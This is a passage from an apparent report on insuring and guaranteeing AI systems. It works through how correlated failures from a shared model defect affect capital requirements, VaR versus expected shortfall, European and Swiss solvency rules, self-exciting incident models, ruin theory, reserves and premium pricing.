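With *p* = 2% this equals 7/√*N*. For a single client, the standard deviation is seven times the expected loss; for 200 clients it is about half the expected loss, and for 20,000 it is 5%. A guarantor therefore needs less capital per client as it takes on more clients. One with 20,000 clients would have an expected loss of $400 million and a 99.5% VaR of about $452 million. It would need capital to cover the difference, roughly $2,600 per client, compared with $30,000 for the guarantor with 200.

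Flo and Rudolf, who spent a month exploring a start-up to insure AI, give a simpler example. An insurer with no capital sells policies for £100, each with a 10% chance of a £600 claim. If it sells ten, two or more claims bankrupt it, and the chance of that is 26%. If it sells 100, it takes 17 claims to exceed the £10,000 in premiums, and the chance of bankruptcy falls to about 2%. Flo and Rudolf give 0.2%, but that is the chance of 20 or more claims.

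Contract limits help too. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, treats software subscriptions with usage caps as a form of insurance and simulates 10,000 subscribers. Switching to a distribution with many more very expensive users raised the average cost in the worst 1% of periods by only about 2%, because the cap limits each user's cost. Similarly, the guarantor's $1 million limit makes the number of failures matter much more than the size of any one of them. But the simulation assumes that users are independent, and Gomes notes that a drop in model quality or a rapidly spreading exploit would break that assumption.

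### Adding one shared failure

Now suppose that in 1% of years a defect in a common model makes exactly 100 of the 200 clients fail, with every client equally likely to be among them. In the other 99% of years, clients fail independently, each with a probability of 1.515%. A client's overall probability of failing in a given year is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01515 = 2%, the same as before, and the expected loss is still $4 million.

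The 99.5% VaR is now $100 million, because losses reach that amount in 1% of years. This portfolio needs $96 million of capital, compared with $6 million for the independent one. An underwriter who examined the clients one at a time would find no difference between the two portfolios. Past failures wouldn't help much either, because in 99 years out of 100 the second portfolio looks slightly safer, averaging three failures instead of four.

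Moderate increases in capital don't make insolvency less likely here. The guarantor fails about once a century whether it has $10 million or $99 million to pay claims. But more capital does increase what clients recover after a shared failure. With $4 million of premiums, they would get 24 cents on the dollar if the guarantor had $20 million of capital, and 84 cents if it had $80 million.

The effect of the shared failure on any two clients is easy to miss. They both fail in about 0.27% of years, compared with 0.04% if they were independent. The correlation between their losses is

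*ρ* = (P(both fail) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)) ≈ (0.0027 − 0.0004) / 0.0196 ≈ 0.12

This looks small, but it applies to every pair, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of clients. To get the variance of the whole portfolio, add the *N* individual variances to the covariances of all *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs, each of which is *ρp*(1 − *p*):

Variance = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

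For 200 clients the term in square brackets is about 24.5, which raises the standard deviation from $2 million to $9.8 million. Dividing the standard deviation by the expected loss again gives the relative risk:

√(((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)*ρ*])

As *N* grows, the 1/*N* terms vanish and leave 7√*ρ*, or about 2.4. The guarantor's relative risk is already 2.45 with 200 clients, so adding more with the same dependence would hardly reduce it, however many it added. Its 200 clients provide as much diversification as about eight independent ones.

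*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) derives the same floor for insurance of AI agents. If a shared failure with probability *q* raises the average loss per client from *a* to *b*, the variance of the average loss approaches *q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *a*)² as the number of clients grows. In the running example, this gives a standard deviation of about $48,000 per client, compared with an expected loss of $20,000.

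Better information about individual clients does not remove the floor. In a simulated portfolio, Xu and colleagues reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 by using records of each agent's actions and details of the customer and task. The insurer still could not pay its claims from premiums unless it also charged for extreme losses. The test was harsher than a real insurer's situation because it allowed no outside capital, but it shows that accurate pricing does not by itself ensure solvency.

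### How much $20 million can guarantee

The guarantor can also reverse the calculation, starting with its capital to find the largest total of contract limits it can support. The first case assumes that premiums are spent on staff and testing, so capital must pay every claim. If failures are independent, the 99.5% VaR reaches $20 million at roughly 550 clients, so the guarantor can promise about $550 million. With the shared failure, half the clients can fail at once, so $20 million supports only 40 clients, or $40 million of limits. The guarantor could instead keep all 200 clients and promise each $200,000.

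If premiums cover expected losses, capital is needed only for worse-than-average years. The independent portfolio can then grow to roughly $2.8 billion of limits. The portfolio with the shared failure gains less than $2 million, because each client pays $20,000 in premium but adds $500,000 to losses in a shared-failure year.

For any shared failure with a chance clearly above 0.5% a year, the total limits a guarantor can support are roughly its capital divided by the share of clients the failure hits. The market figures in the previous section imply that at least 27% of the guarantor's clients depend on one provider. If a failure hit all of those clients and no others, $20 million of capital would support at most about $74 million of limits, and less if the provider's share is above 27%.

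### How VaR can hide a shared failure

If the chance of the shared failure were 0.4% a year instead of 1%, and the independent risk were slightly higher so that each client's total risk stayed at 2%, the 99.5% VaR would fall from $100 million to $11 million. With $24 million to pay claims, the guarantor would appear to have more than twice what it needs, although a shared failure would still cost it $100 million.

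VaR is the loss at which the worst 0.5% of years begin, and it doesn't reflect how much larger the losses in those years can be. *Expected shortfall* (ES), also called conditional or tail VaR, is the average loss across those years. Here four-fifths of the worst 0.5% are shared-failure years that cost $100 million, and the rest cost about $11 million on average. The ES is therefore 0.8 × $100 million + 0.2 × $11 million, or about $82 million.

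| Portfolio of 200 clients | Expected loss | 99.5% VaR | 99.5% ES | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | $4m | $10m | $11m | $10m |
| Shared failure, 0.4% a year | $4m | $11m | $82m | $46m |
| Shared failure, 1% a year | $4m | $100m | $100m | $100m |

VaR also jumps from $12 million to $100 million when the chance of a shared failure rises from 0.49% to 0.51%. Nobody can estimate the probability of a model defect that precisely. The scenario in the previous section produced a range of 0.15% to 9.6%, so a guarantor could defend an estimate on either side of the jump, and has a reason to choose the lower side, which requires less capital. ES rises steadily with the probability, so a small change in the estimate cannot remove most of the capital requirement.

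A guarantor can reduce its capital requirement under VaR by splitting up its business. Imagine two companies whose clients use different models, each with an independent 0.4% chance of a $100 million loss and no other risks. Each company's 99.5% VaR is zero. If they merge, the chance of at least one such loss is about 0.8%, and their VaR rises to $100 million. By this measure the merged company is riskier, even though it has twice the capital to cover either loss. ES falls when they merge, from a total of $160 million ($80 million each) to about $100 million. Gomes recommends ES because it is "coherent", which means among other things that merging two portfolios never increases the total requirement.

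### The European and Swiss standards

EU insurance law uses VaR. Article 101 of the Solvency II Directive, as set out in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, requires an insurer to hold enough capital to withstand its losses over one year with 99.5% confidence. The requirement covers claims, investment losses, defaults by business partners and operational failures. It includes new business that the insurer expects to write over the following 12 months. For existing business, it covers only unexpected losses, because the insurer is assumed to have already provided for the expected ones.

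Switzerland uses ES. FINMA's *Swiss Solvency Test (SST)* (2016), a circular from the Swiss financial regulator, sets the default measure as the average of the worst 1% of outcomes over a year. The two standards nearly agree for the independent portfolio in the table and for losses that follow a bell curve, where the 99.5% VaR is 2.58 standard deviations above the mean and the 99% ES is 2.67 above it.

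The two standards require different amounts of capital for the shared failure, which has a 0.4% chance. Based on claims alone, and after subtracting the expected $4 million, the European standard would require about $7 million and the Swiss one about $42 million. The guarantor's $20 million would meet only the European standard. The Swiss standard is better suited to guarantees of AI systems, but a guarantor that met it exactly would still have only $46 million to pay $100 million of claims after the shared failure.

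Both rules also depend on the insurer's model of its own risks. If the model treats clients as independent, either rule would require only about $6 million of capital, however large the true risk. The one-year horizon leaves out further losses from the same defects in later years. A certifier or auditor that is not legally an insurer may not be subject to these rules at all.

### Correlations too small to notice

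A guarantor will rarely know that its clients' losses have a correlation of 0.12, and it may find no correlation in its data. *The Unholy Trinity* (Kousky and Cooke, 2009) examines three properties of losses that undermine diversification: very small correlations, tail dependence and fat tails. Its evidence comes from natural disasters, for which insurers have decades of records.

Flood insurance claims in 500 random pairs of US counties had an average correlation of 0.04, and 91% of the pairs had correlations too small to distinguish statistically from zero. The average correlation rose to 0.23 between the total claims of random groups of 100 counties, and to 0.71 between those of groups of 500. Adding up the claims cancels much of the variation peculiar to each county and leaves the variation they share, such as that caused by wet years.

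For clients with equal risks, the correlation between the total losses of two groups of *N* clients is *Nρ*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*). If two guarantors in the running example took 100 of the 200 clients each, their yearly losses would have a correlation of about 0.93, so a reinsurer (an insurer of insurers) that covered both would in effect be covering the same risk twice.

A hidden correlation is more dangerous for a larger guarantor. Suppose the true correlation between clients' losses is 0.01, far too low to detect in a few years of claims. Compared with independent losses, this multiplies the standard deviation of total losses by about 1.7 with 200 clients and by about 14 with 20,000. The largest guarantors, which appear to gain most from pooling, would therefore be the most undercapitalised.

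Kousky and Cooke calculate how correlation between losses changes how much money an insurer needs. In their example, an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss. To cover its losses in 99.5% of years, it needs $1.26 million if losses are independent and $9.1 million if every pair of losses has a correlation of 0.1. The expected loss is $100 per policy, and the insurer needs $126 per policy in the first case and $911 in the second.

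Their calculation assumes that total losses follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when losses are correlated and rare. In the running example, it would understate the 99.5% VaR as $29 million instead of $100 million if the chance of a shared failure is 1%, and overstate it as $20 million instead of $11 million if the chance is 0.4%. To calculate capital, the guarantor therefore needs to know the size and probability of the worst losses as well as the average correlation.

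### Tail dependence and fat tails

Two losses have *tail dependence* if an extreme value of one makes an extreme value of the other more likely, however high the threshold for "extreme". Formally, tail dependence is the limit, as *r* approaches 100, of the probability that one loss exceeds its *r*th percentile given that the other exceeds its own. In Florida, for example, a river can flood without high winds, and a windstorm can bring little rain, but a severe hurricane causes both wind and flood damage. When Kousky and Cooke ranked monthly claims by county for 2002 to 2006, the highest wind claims and the highest flood claims tended to occur together.

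Ordinary correlation is a bad guide to how likely extreme losses are to occur together. Kousky and Cooke simulated sums of 40 weakly linked variables under different assumptions about their dependence. Two assumptions produced the same correlation of 0.40 between sums, but extreme values clustered visibly under only one. The normal copula, a standard way of modelling dependence, gives no tail dependence unless the correlation is perfect. A guarantor that fitted it to quiet years could match the observed correlation and still greatly underestimate the chance of mass failure. Cooke, Kousky and Joe (2010), in *Micro Correlations and Tail Dependence*, add that tail dependence, too, seems to grow in the flood data as claims are added together.

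Clients of one AI model could easily show the same pattern, with unrelated failures in ordinary months and many simultaneous ones after a bad update.

Losses have a *fat tail* if very large ones remain fairly likely. In the usual model, the probability of a loss greater than *x* is roughly *kx*^(−*α*) when *x* is large, where *k* and *α* are positive constants. The variance is infinite if *α* is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite if *α* is 1 or less. Past averages are then a poor guide to future losses, because a single new disaster can outweigh the whole record. Pooling fat-tailed losses is also a poor way to reduce risk. Kousky and Cooke found that combining random groups of ten counties made crop losses much less extreme, but flood claims remained fat-tailed even in groups of 50.

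Contract limits protect the guarantor from the most extreme version of this problem, since it can never owe more than $1 million to one client or $200 million in total. But the number of clients that fail together can still vary enormously between events. Kousky and Cooke found that natural disaster deaths per county had a very fat tail but deaths per inhabitant did not, because the deadliest disasters were the ones that struck populous counties rather than the most violent ones. By analogy, an ordinary defect in a model that 150 clients use could cost the guarantor more than a severe defect in a model that five use.

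### When the guarantor cannot estimate the dependence

Suppose the guarantor trusts its estimate of each client's risk but knows nothing about how often clients fail together. It can still calculate the worst case. Let *L* be the total loss in millions of dollars. Since *L* is never negative and its average is *Np*, Markov's inequality applies:

P(*L* ≥ *x*) ≤ *Np*/*x*

If losses of *x* or more were likelier than this, they alone would push the average above *Np*. For the VaR at confidence level *c* to be as high as *x*, losses of at least *x* must have a probability of at least 1 − *c*. So *x* cannot exceed *Np*/(1 − *c*), and it cannot exceed the total limits, *N*. As a share of total limits, then:

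Worst-case VaR = the smaller of 1 and *p*/(1 − *c*)

At *p* = 2% and 99.5% confidence, the second term is 0.02/0.005 = 4, so the worst case is 100% of limits. Everything the guarantor knows is consistent with all 200 clients failing together in 2% of years. It would therefore have to hold the full $200 million, and its $20 million of capital would support only $20 million of limits. Pooling would then provide no benefit over putting the full amount of each guarantee in escrow.

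Reducing each client's risk lowers the worst case only when *p* is below 0.5%, so halving the risk from 2% to 1% leaves the worst case at 100% of limits. At *p* = 0.1%, it is 20% of limits, or $40 million, compared with $2 million if failures are independent. To cover all 200 clients with $20 million however their failures depend on one another, the guarantor would need each client's annual risk to be at most 0.05%. Even 1,000 client-years without a failure would not establish a rate that low.

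Perfect correlation is not always the worst case for VaR. If each client's annual risk is 0.1% and all 200 always fail together, the 99.5% VaR is zero, because the disaster happens in only 0.1% of years. VaR is highest when a smaller event hits almost 40 clients slightly more than once in 200 years. The ES is about $40 million in both cases.

Gomes notes that losses cannot exceed the total of all limits, but calls this ceiling loose. It is loose if users are independent, or nearly so. A guarantor that has risky clients and doesn't know how their failures depend on each other needs capital equal to the full total. It needs less if it can prove that some failures cannot coincide, for instance because two groups of clients share no model, host, tool or test. A low average correlation in past claims would not be enough.

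Leung and colleagues scored dependence on a few foundation models against six conditions for private insurance, and judged that it fails three: independent losses, a bounded maximum loss and an affordable premium. A guarantor can cap its own loss with contract limits, but the total loss across the market has no such cap. None of the products they examined covers losses that build up across several insurers.

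### Why guarantors may refuse to share the risk

A guarantor whose clients all use one model could exchange part of its risk with guarantors whose clients use other models. In *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden explain why insurers may decline to do this even when the market as a whole has enough capital. This trap can arise when losses have heavy tails and insurers have limited liability, so their owners can lose no more than they have invested.

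A simplified example shows how the trap works. Several guarantors have $20 million of capital each, and each faces an independent 1% chance per year of a $100 million shared failure. They agree to split every such loss equally. (Premiums and smaller losses are left out.)

| Guarantors sharing | Cost to each if one shared failure occurs | Yearly chance that each becomes insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m | 1.0% |
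| 2 | $50m | 2.0% |
| 3 | $33m | 3.0% |
| 4 | $25m | 3.9% |
| 5 | $20m | 0.1% |

With two, three or four members, one shared failure is still large enough to bankrupt them all, so each new member adds another way for the group to fail. Five members can barely absorb one shared failure and become insolvent only if two occur in the same year.

The owners object before then because their liability is limited. In a shared failure, a guarantor on its own loses its $20 million of capital, and its clients bear the other $80 million of losses. With one partner, those clients recover $40 million instead of $20 million, but the owners lose their capital twice as often. Each guarantor would therefore join a group of five but not a group of two, so a large group may never form if it has to grow one member at a time. Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that a central agency may have a role in coordinating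 insurers, which in this example would mean getting all five guarantors to commit at once.

Buyers can also keep a market from working. *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015) finds that if customers know their claims are correlated, demand can rise with price when prices are low. One plausible reason is that an insurer that charges very little will not be able to pay everyone. The paper concludes that such a market's collapse can be a stable equilibrium, so the market might not recover without help.

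AI guarantors would have trouble finding five independent risks to share. Most deployments depend on three model providers, and even their models may not fail independently. Three guarantors, each specialising in one provider's clients, would be in the third row of the table, where sharing triples each one's chance of insolvency. Each would need about $33 million of capital, instead of $20 million, for the arrangement to survive a single shared failure.

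## Allowing for failures that repeat

A one-year capital calculation treats a failure as finished once the guarantor has paid for it, so it leaves out three ways failures can repeat. One defect can cause several incidents before anyone fixes it, a client that has failed can fail again, and a new shared failure can occur in a later year, before the guarantor has replaced the capital it lost.

### One defect, many incidents

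Cyber insurers already model strings of incidents, because attackers reuse methods that work. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) traces the development of these models from Poisson processes, in which attacks arrive independently, to Hawkes processes, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. *An expansion formula for Hawkes processes and application to cyber-insurance derivatives* (2021) warns that insurers who assume independent arrivals may underestimate the risk.

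A Hawkes process works like a family tree. Some incidents arise on their own, and each incident then triggers *r* others on average. Those trigger *r*² more, and so on, so if *r* is below 1, one original incident leads to an average total of

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

If original incidents arrive independently, at an average of *μ* a year, and the number that each incident triggers follows a Poisson distribution, then:

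Average total = *μ*/(1 − *r*)

Variance of total = *μ*/(1 − *r*)³

The variance grows faster than the average because it depends on the squared size of each family, and a few families become very large.

Suppose the four failures a year in the running example are original incidents, and every incident costs $1 million and hits a different client. The guarantor has set its premiums for four failures, so it has $24 million to pay claims.

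| *r* | Average incidents a year | Standard deviation | Chance of 25 or more | 99.5% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | negligible | $10m |
| 0.5 | 8 | 5.7 | 1.5% | $30m |
| 0.8 | 20 | 22 | 27% | about $130m |

When *r* rises from 0 to 0.5, the average cost doubles but the 99.5% VaR triples. The formula somewhat overstates the largest losses at *r* = 0.8 because it does not account for a spreading failure eventually running out of new clients to hit. Epidemic models correct for this by counting the targets that are still vulnerable.

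The guarantor can miss this danger if it looks only at its average number of failures. For a given average *m*, the standard deviation is √*m*/(1 − *r*). With an average of four failures a year, the standard deviation is 2 if failures are independent and 4 if *r* is 0.5. The variance divided by the average is 1/(1 − *r*)², so the guarantor can roughly estimate *r* from how much its monthly failure counts vary, provided repeats usually follow within days.

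### What determines *r*

*r* is the rate at which an incident produces others multiplied by how long it continues to do so. The rate depends on how easily attackers can copy the method, or how many other systems will receive the same input. The duration depends on how long it takes to notice and fix the problem. If an incident leads to another every 20 days on average, and detection and repair take 10 days, *r* is 0.5. If they take 16 days, *r* is 0.8, the average number of incidents a year rises from 8 to 20, and the guarantor's average annual cost rises by $12 million.

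*Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023) estimated *r* from 2,528 publicly reported cyberattacks in 2021. A standard Hawkes model gave 0.61, which implies that earlier attacks triggered about 61% of the total. But some attacks come close together because they exploit the same newly published software flaw, not because one triggered another. Adding the publication dates of known flaws to the model reduced *r* to 0.36.

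The error can be large enough to reverse a guarantor's conclusions. In a simulation with a true *r* of 0.71, the standard model gave an estimate of 1.04, which would mean that incidents multiply without end, while the model that included outside triggers gave 0.69. An AI guarantor should therefore record the dates of model updates and newly published attack methods alongside its claims. The estimate of 0.36 comes from reported attacks on organisations of every kind, so a guarantor cannot simply adopt it for AI failures.

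One defect can also keep causing incidents long after it becomes public. The most exploited flaw in the database was in the widely used Log4j software. It accounted for 30 recorded attacks, and new attacks were still appearing more than six months after the first.

Boumezoued and colleagues also simulated a ten-day outbreak in which an insurer starts responding on day three and can help five policyholders a day. Reducing the rate of spontaneous attacks helped most. Repairing affected systems faster had little effect, partly because *r* was already low, at 0.36. With a higher *r*, a guarantor would benefit more from fast repairs.

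### The same client failing again

*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) uses a version of the Hawkes process in which one incident can make others more likely, and it separates the effect on the same policyholder from the effect on other policyholders. The Log4j records do not show whether any organisation was attacked again after installing the fix, so a guarantor needs to collect this information itself.

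Whether failures repeat at one client or spread between clients affects both the guarantor's costs and the remedy. With a $1 million limit, eight incidents at one client cost the guarantor $1 million if the limit covers the whole year, but up to $8 million if it applies to each incident. Eight incidents, one at each of eight clients, cost $8 million either way. Repeated failures at one client suggest that the client's own controls are weak, and the guarantor can suspend its certificate. If failures spread between clients, suspending the first client's certificate doesn't protect the others.

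### Longer horizons and the theory of ruin

Many clients want a guarantee for as long as they use a system, and small yearly probabilities add up. A shared failure with a 1% chance each year has a 9.6% chance of happening at least once in ten years:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

A guarantor with a 0.5% chance of ruin each year has about a 4.9% chance of ruin over ten years. To keep the ten-year chance at 0.5%, it would have to reduce the yearly chance to about 0.05%. In the model-update scenario described earlier, the yearly probability is between 0.15% and 9.6%, so the ten-year probability is between 1.5% and 64%.

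These calculations assume that the guarantor starts every year with the same capital and the same risks. *Ruin theory*, a branch of insurance mathematics that dates from 1903, instead follows the guarantor's funds continuously. The standard equation for the surplus at time *t* is

*U*(*t*) = *u* + *ct* − (*Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*_*N*(*t*))

where *u* is the starting capital, *c* is the premium income per year, *N*(*t*) is the number of claims so far, and each *Y* is the size of one claim. Ruin occurs when *U*(*t*) first falls below zero. Palmowski, Pojer and Thonhauser (2023), in *Exact asymptotics of ruin probabilities with linear Hawkes arrivals*, point out that ruin in this technical sense need not mean bankruptcy, because the company may still be able to act.

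If premiums only match average claims, as the break-even premium of $20,000 per client does in the running example, the guarantor will eventually be ruined, however much capital it starts with. A higher premium gives it a chance of surviving indefinitely. Suppose it has $20 million of capital and four independent failures a year, with no shared failure. If it earns 25% more than its average claims and keeps all the profit, its chance of ever being ruined is about 0.02%.

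Repeated incidents make eventual ruin much more likely. With *r* = 0.5, average claims rise to $8 million a year. Even if the guarantor charges $10 million a year to keep the same 25% margin, its chance of eventual ruin is about 11%, and it would need about $92 million of capital to bring that back down to 0.02%. These figures treat all the incidents in a family as one large claim, payable at once. Palmowski and colleagues prove that this can overstate the chance of ruin but never understate it, because the guarantor actually collects premiums while later claims are still arriving.

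If the guarantor doesn't know that incidents trigger others, it will charge only $5 million a year against claims that average $8 million. It will lose $3 million a year on average, which will use up its $20 million in less than seven years. Aubert, Chevalier and Ly Vath (2025) state in *Optimal dividend and capital injection under self-exciting claims* that ruin is certain if *r* is 1 or more, or if premiums do not exceed average claims, including triggered ones.

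Retaining profits is also a slow way to build enough capital for a large shared failure. With a 25% margin over $4 million of claims, the guarantor adds about $1 million a year to its capital. At that rate, its capital would take 80 years to grow from $20 million to the $100 million that a shared failure could cost.

### Less capital means less cover

A guarantor that survives a large loss can guarantee less afterwards. If half its clients can fail at once and capital must pay every claim, a $10 million loss that cuts its capital from $20 million to $10 million also cuts the limits it can support from $40 million to $20 million. If failures are independent, the same loss cuts the number of clients it can cover by more than half, from about 550 to about 220, because a smaller pool needs more capital per client.

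The guarantor cannot make this cut immediately because it has already signed contracts for the rest of the year. Until those contracts expire, it has too little capital to back its promises. When they expire, it must turn clients away or reduce their limits unless it can raise new money.

Its owners may not supply that money. In the model that Aubert and colleagues studied, the owners inject capital only after the surplus has fallen below zero, and only if the shortfall is small compared with the company's future value to them. The most they will pay in is

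(value of the company to its owners at zero surplus) / (cost to them of each dollar injected)

If the company would be worth $12 million with no surplus, and each dollar of new capital costs the owners $1.20 including fees and lost opportunities, they will cover a shortfall of up to $10 million. If the shortfall is larger, they will abandon the company. When claims start arriving faster, the company's value falls or at best stays the same, so the owners are no more willing to cover a shortfall during a burst of failures than in a quiet period, and often less willing.

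Natural disasters have caused this kind of shortage across whole markets. Chichilnisky (1997), in *Property Cat Woes Have Financial Solutions*, reports that the supply of catastrophe reinsurance in the United States fell by more than 30% between 1989 and 1993. The average insurer's reinsurance programme shrank from about $144 million before Hurricane Andrew struck in August 1992 to $94 million by the following January.

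Reinsurers might have withdrawn because they had lost capital, or because Andrew led them to raise their estimates of hurricane risk. *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance* (Froot and O'Connell, 1999) tested the two explanations using contracts from 1970 to 1994 arranged by the largest broker in the market. If reinsurers are short of capital after a hurricane, the price of all cover should rise, because the same capital backs every contract, whereas learning about hurricanes alone should not raise the price of earthquake cover. The evidence mainly supported a shortage of capital. After allowing for differences in exposure, a $10 billion disaster raised average prices by 19% to 40% and reduced the amount of reinsurance bought by 5% to 16%.

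Cyber insurance went through something similar without any single disaster. GAO, the US government's audit office, reported in May 2021 that the growing number of attacks had led insurers to reduce coverage limits in sectors such as healthcare and education. Later that year The Hindu reported that, after heavy ransomware losses, nearly every insurer that had offered £10 million of cyber cover had reduced it to £5 million. One technology company's cover fell from £130 million to £55 million while its premium doubled to £500,000, so each pound of cover cost almost five times as much. Insurers had also learned more about the risk, so these cuts don't show how much a shortage of capital contributed.

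Clients suffer more if they need the guarantee to operate. Trout and colleagues describe how insurers excluded terrorism from many policies after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Borrowers could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their bank loans, which halted major construction projects and grounded commercial aircraft. If hospitals or banks had to hold an AI guarantee, one shared failure could force them to switch off systems that were working properly.

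### Updating the estimate after a shared failure

Kousky finds in *Revised Risk Assessments and the Insurance Industry* that insurers are more likely to revise their estimates after a disaster when the pattern of losses is unknown or changing. AI losses fit that description better than hurricane losses do. After a shared AI failure, a guarantor may therefore have less capital and also good reason to think its remaining clients are riskier than it had assumed.

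Suppose the guarantor's clients all use one provider's model. It thinks there is a 90% chance that the provider tests its updates well, in which case the yearly probability of a shared failure is 0.5%, and a 10% chance that it tests them badly, in which case the probability is 5.5%. Its overall estimate is the familiar 1%:

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%

Then a shared failure happens. Bad testing accounted for 0.55 percentage points of the 1%, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the provider tests badly is now 0.55/1 = 55%. The new estimate for next year is

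0.45 × 0.5% + 0.55 × 5.5% ≈ 3.3%

The guarantor should apply this higher figure to every client that uses the provider, including those the failure didn't affect. A shared failure affects half the clients, so each client's total risk rises from 2% to about 3.1% a year, and its break-even premium rises from $20,000 to about $31,000. The chance of another shared failure within ten years is now about 26%.

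Repairing the defect prevents it from causing more claims, but the guarantor's estimate of future failures should stay higher than before the failure, because the provider's testing let the defect through and might miss the next one. Evidence that the provider has changed its testing would justify a lower estimate, as would an investigation that traced the failure to something else, such as a cloud host. The guarantor would then have to raise its estimate for every client of that host. If the guarantor's own safety test missed the defect, it should also reconsider its estimates for clients of other providers that passed the same test.

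### Claims that arrive years later

A guarantor may not learn about a failure in the year it happens. A biased hiring tool could reject applicants for months before anyone notices, and the lawsuits could take years. Insurers call such claims *incurred but not reported* (IBNR), and set aside a *reserve* to pay them. Unlike capital, a reserve is for claims that have already arisen. (Gomes uses "reserve" for both.)

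Suppose clients of the guarantor in the running example report half of their failures in the year they happen, 30% a year later and 20% the year after that. In an average first year, the guarantor receives $2 million of claims against $4 million of premiums. It should keep the other $2 million in reserve for failures not yet reported, rather than count it as profit. By the end of the second year the reserve should be $2.8 million, of which $2 million is for that year's unreported failures and $0.8 million is for the first year's. If the guarantor pays this money to its owners as dividends, or uses it to support new contracts, it will have to pay the late claims from its capital.

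Delays in reporting are much more dangerous when the failures have a common cause. If a guarantor with $24 million pays $1 million to each of 20 clients who report failures from one defect, it has $4 million left and appears solvent. But if another 20 clients have yet to report the same failure, it was already insolvent when the first claims arrived. The later claimants will get only 20% of what they are owed, although the earlier ones were paid in full. A guarantor that suspects more claims are coming therefore has to estimate the total before it pays the first claimants in full.

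Late reports also distort the estimate of *r*. They always make the most recent months look quieter than they were, so a guarantor that counts only reported claims may think an outbreak is dying out while it is still growing. Insurers in older lines of business correct recent counts using the delays they have seen in past claims. An AI guarantor has few past claims, and the delays will probably differ between an agent that loses money in a day and one that gives slightly wrong medical advice for a year. Until it knows these delays, it should hold a larger reserve than it would calculate from its own short record.

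## Setting the premium

The break-even premium of $20,000 in the running example covers only average claims. A guarantor also has to pay its staff and testers, and it has to earn the return that investors expect for putting up capital to cover bad years. Shared failures require so much capital that this return can cost clients more than the claims do.

### The parts of the price

Premium = expected loss + expenses + *r* × capital + charge for uncertain estimates

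Here *r* is the yearly return that investors require for putting their money at risk, on top of what it would earn in safe investments. The calculations below assume that *r* is 8% and leave out expenses.

With independent failures, the guarantor needs $6 million of capital above its expected loss. An 8% return on that is $480,000, or $2,400 for each of its 200 clients, so $1 million of cover costs $22,400 a year. With the shared failure, which hits half the clients in 1% of years, it needs $96 million. The return is then $7.68 million, or $38,400 per client, and the price is $58,400. The expected loss is $20,000 per client in both cases. (The return that clients pay also helps to cover claims, so the guarantor could hold slightly less capital. Allowing for this would lower the second price to about $55,600.)

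The difference depends mostly on how many clients fail together. If the shared failure hit 20 clients instead of 100, and each client's total risk stayed at 2%, the price would be $26,400. If it hit all 200, the price would be $98,400.

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of companies adopting AI, builds its premiums from similar parts and uses an assumed pricing multiplier of 2.95.

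### Dividing the cost of capital among clients

A guarantor whose clients use different models shouldn't charge them all the same amount for capital, because some contribute more to its worst years. Let *X*ᵢ be the yearly claims of client *i*. The capital that the client should pay for is

*K*ᵢ = E[*X*ᵢ in the guarantor's worst years] − E[*X*ᵢ]

where E means the average. The premium, before expenses and any charge for uncertainty, is

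*P*ᵢ = E[*X*ᵢ] + *r* × *K*ᵢ

The "worst years" are those with the largest total losses across all clients, such as the worst 1%. The clients' average claims in those years add up to the guarantor's expected shortfall, so the individual charges add up to the full cost of its capital.

Suppose 150 clients use model A and 50 use model B. Each model has an independent 1% chance per year of a defect that makes half its clients fail, and every client's total risk is still 2%. A defect in model A costs $75 million, so the worst 1% of years are those in which it happens. In those years, a client using model A has a 50% chance of failing and average claims of $500,000, so its *K* is $480,000 and its premium is $58,400. A client using model B is no more likely to fail in those years than in others, so its *K* is zero and it pays $20,000. The guarantor's capital for model A would more than cover the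 $25 million cost of a defect in model B.

| Clients on A and B | Premium on A | Premium on B | Average premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 0 | $58,400 | – | $58,400 |
| 150 and 50 | $58,400 | $20,000 | $48,800 |
| 100 and 100 | $39,600 | $39,600 | $39,600 |

A client's price therefore depends on who else the guarantor covers. A company that uses model A would get a lower price from a guarantor whose clients mostly use model B. If many companies shopped around, each guarantor would end up with a more even mix of models.

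The B clients' discount is justified only to the extent that the models fail independently. If one in five of model A's defects also affected half of B's clients, a B client's premium would rise from $20,000 to about $27,400.

Xu and colleagues use a simpler charge, based on each contract's expected loss and its average loss in the worst 5% of cases. That average is $400,000 for every client here, because each has a 2% chance of losing $1 million, which makes up two-fifths of the worst 5%. The charge would therefore be the same for A and B clients, and the guarantor would have to set it at $48,800 to recover its costs. B clients would overpay by $28,800 and might leave. A clients would underpay by $9,600 and have a reason to join, so the guarantor would become more dependent on model A.

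### Evaluations, permissions and sector

Expected loss also differs between clients. Trout and colleagues propose a formula that multiplies the severity of a failure by its probability and by how much the client uses the system, then adjusts for the system's features, the client's sector and accumulation. Tests supply two of these inputs. Performance evaluations show how often a system fails under expected conditions. Red teaming, in which testers try to break the system, shows how much damage a failure could do. (It can't strictly set an upper limit, since a better attacker may do worse.)

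For example, suppose an agent handles 50,000 refund requests a year, and an evaluation finds three costly errors in 10,000 test requests. The guarantor would expect 15 errors a year, which would cost $15,000 at $1,000 each. But because this estimate is based on only three errors, its 95% confidence interval runs from about $3,000 to $44,000. A larger test would narrow this range, but it wouldn't show whether the test requests resemble the real ones.

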